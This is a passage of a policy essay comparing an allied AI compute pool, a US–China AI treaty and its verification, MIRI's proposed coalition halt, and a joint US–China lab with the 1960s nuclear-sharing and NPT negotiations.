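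The number of allies that hold a model probably matters more to Washington than to Beijing. China has reason to worry about an ally that could use the model against it, but a careless ally would also make the model easier for Chinese intelligence to obtain. In the 1960s both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, which made it easier for them to agree on a transfer ban.

Finally, partners who had paid for the project would expect compensation if Washington agreed to limit it. Bonn accepted a seat on a planning committee, but AI partners might ask for more because some of them control parts of the supply chain. Forethought lists possible threats, including withholding chip-making equipment from the United States, supplying China instead, and starting a rival project. Continued hosted access would be the obvious compensation, but after the June order that cut off foreign users, partners would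 probably want it guaranteed in writing. Experts quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) complained that Washington was deciding on access to advanced models as it went along.

### How a pool could help

A pool could reduce the number of projects a treaty had to cover. Belfield proposes giving the pool first access to the best chips, so that perhaps four Western frontier developers would become one. Members would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. They could pass some of this information to China, along with edited safety assessments. Belfield thinks a purely national project could hide a training run more easily.

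Merging four developers into one would make monitoring easier only on the Western side, and China would still have to open its own laboratories to some form of checking. The merger would also strengthen the lead that China objects to. Both governments would need officials able to judge the information they received, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The American process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and concentrates on cyber risks.

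Washington might be able to bind its partners more easily than it could in 1966. Forethought's draft does not list approval of members' own large training runs among the major decisions, so the United States could refuse approval to everyone. An American president could promise Beijing a freeze in all nine founding countries and deliver it with the US vote alone. To change the rules permanently, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders' votes unless later members supported the change. Partners could still leave, but they would lose the chips and hosted access that come with membership.

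Washington could also offer to give the pool up, as it gave up the MLF. That worked because Moscow badly wanted the MLF gone, and there is no sign yet of what China would concede to end an AI pool. Bessent, who wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, is unlikely to trade away something that adds to its lead. Creating a pool as a bargaining chip is also risky, since Bonn kept up its claim partly because it hoped to exchange the MLF for progress on reunification.

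### The argument from timing

Moscow tolerated existing nuclear sharing but blocked the sharing that Washington was planning. A government that wanted an AI pool might therefore decide to set one up before negotiations began, so that a treaty would have to allow for it, while a government that wanted a treaty might decide to postpone the pool.

Both conclusions assume that the dual key survived because it already existed, but it may have survived because, unlike the MLF, it left the warheads in American custody. The Nuclear Planning Group helps to separate the two explanations. The group was new and Soviet diplomats had attacked the idea, yet Moscow still signed the treaty. Because the group transferred no weapons, this suggests that what an arrangement handed over mattered more than how old it was. If so, a new AI pool based on hosted access would be less likely to block an agreement than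 a long-standing one that shared model weights.

Timing could matter more for model weights than for warheads, because nobody can reliably take back a copied file. If a pool had distributed weights before talks began, a ban on transfers would preserve its members' advantage, so Beijing might refuse to sign or ask for limits on chips in return.

Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after a pilot project, larger clusters and the merger of the remaining developers. By then the members would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and Washington would find the project harder to abandon. The experience of the 1960s suggests that if Washington wanted to offer to give up the pool as a concession, it should negotiate before building the first cluster.

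### Where AI differs from warheads

Private companies own the leading American models, so Washington could not promise to withhold them, as it did with warheads, unless it had authority over what the companies publish, license and store abroad. A pool could provide some of that authority by bringing the largest training runs under government oversight. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely and expects companies to join for profit, so they too would want compensation if a treaty stopped the work.

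The 1966 concession was also easy because American law already kept warheads in American hands. No comparable statute reserves model weights to the US government. The June order on Mythos 5 rested on export controls, and a future president could permit transfers as easily as forbid them. Washington would therefore give up more by promising not to share weights than it did by making the nuclear promise, and Beijing would have less reason to trust the new promise.

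Verification is harder too, since a copied model is much easier to hide than a fleet of missile ships. Scher and colleagues propose checking training instead. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, the treaty's members would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would monitor how data centres used them. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. These checks could reveal a large training run but not an ally's secret copy of a finished model, so a cap on training would be easier to verify than a ban on transfers.

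Weak verification need not rule out an agreement. Stafford and Trager find that agreements to share technology can hold even when neither side can fully observe the other. Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the safer subjects for American and Chinese scientists to research together. The American and Soviet governments similarly tested methods of nuclear verification together during the Cold War.

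China's own conduct is the other large difference. Moscow gave its allies no access to nuclear weapons, so it could attack NATO's sharing without obvious hypocrisy. China is a leading source of open-weight models, and Xi promoted them when he launched his AI organisation. If Beijing accused an allied pool of spreading dangerous technology, Washington could point to the Chinese models already in circulation. But Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. If it adopted them, China would give up less by accepting a rule that bound both countries, and it could criticise allied sharing more freely.

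### A pool without the United States

Washington could end the MLF by withdrawing its offer, but it could not withdraw a project that belonged to other countries, such as the partnership of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues propose. As with a Franco-German bomb, the United States could discourage the project but could not offer to cancel it in a deal with Beijing.

Belfield doubts that such a pool would be a credible rival. It could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection.

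An allied pool would obstruct a US–China agreement by making it less useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A successful pool of bridge powers would presumably shorten that time.

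The danger is greatest under a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. The German supercomputer Jupiter could reach that limit in about 29 hours, so a treaty that strict would be of little use without the Europeans.

The prospect of a third competitor could also bring Washington and Beijing together. China's nuclear programme pushed Moscow both towards and away from a treaty, since Moscow had more reason to make concessions before China's 1964 nuclear test than after it. Similarly, a bridge-power project might make a US–China agreement more urgent while the project was behind, and less valuable once it had caught up.

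Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning countries that refused to join. The bridge powers might see this as India saw the NPT, as an attempt by strong states to deny others what they already have. China might even prefer that an allied pool succeed, because it would weaken the American position and its members might trade with China, in which case Washington would be the one demanding that the pool end.

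### A coalition instead of a non-proliferation treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the NPT is the wrong model for their treaty. The NPT is meant to keep dangerous weapons out of the wrong hands, while their treaty would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The essay compares their treaty to a military coalition in which rivals fight a common enemy. Its examples include the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

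Under this kind of agreement, much of the dispute over allied sharing would disappear. Dobrynin's question about who could outvote whom mattered because some states would keep nuclear weapons and others would not. If nobody may train a more powerful model, it matters little whether an American company or an allied pool owns the data centre. An existing pool would have to stop training but could keep using current models. China's commitment to equal rights would also fit better with a general halt than with a treaty that let only two countries develop frontier models. Some inequality would remain, because the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that runs the agreement.

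The essay admits that the comparison is imperfect. Superintelligence is not an external enemy like an invading army, and governments may doubt that the threat is real or that they can defeat it. The essay expects the danger to become clearer with time, but its historical examples give limited support for that. They are all coalitions that did form, so they cannot show how often rivals failed to unite in time. Most of them also formed after an attack had begun, whereas MIRI's coalition would have to act before anyone built superintelligence. By MIRI's own account, the United States would also lose its lead under the halt, so a pool formed to protect that lead would be a direct obstacle to the agreement.

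### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, the law and philosophy scholars Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject a halt to advanced AI development. They argue that countries that cut their nuclear arsenals could spend the money on something else, but countries that gave up advanced AI would lose medical, scientific and economic gains. They propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The two governments would channel their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would train one model and adapt it separately for each country. As long as the laboratory stayed the best in the world, neither government would need to fear that the other was ahead.

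Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of espionage and theft. Goldstein and Salib answer that leaks between the rivals would do no harm if the aim is for both to advance together. That answer works only as long as both governments put their best work into the joint laboratory, and each could still run a secret project.

Their plan has another drawback. They point out that copying a model is practically free, but they also want the two countries to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally. If the division covered all AI computing power, Abecassis and colleagues' estimates imply that the United States would have to hand over about two-fifths of its share. Trump has refused to open American AI to China at all. International science projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the fusion reactor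 that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule.

An allied pool and a joint US–China laboratory would compete for the same chips and researchers. If the pool produced better models, the laboratory would no longer reassure Beijing, so Washington would probably have to choose between them. If it chose the laboratory, the allies would learn the terms after Washington and Beijing had settled them, much as West Germany learned the US–Soviet terms in the autumn of 1966.
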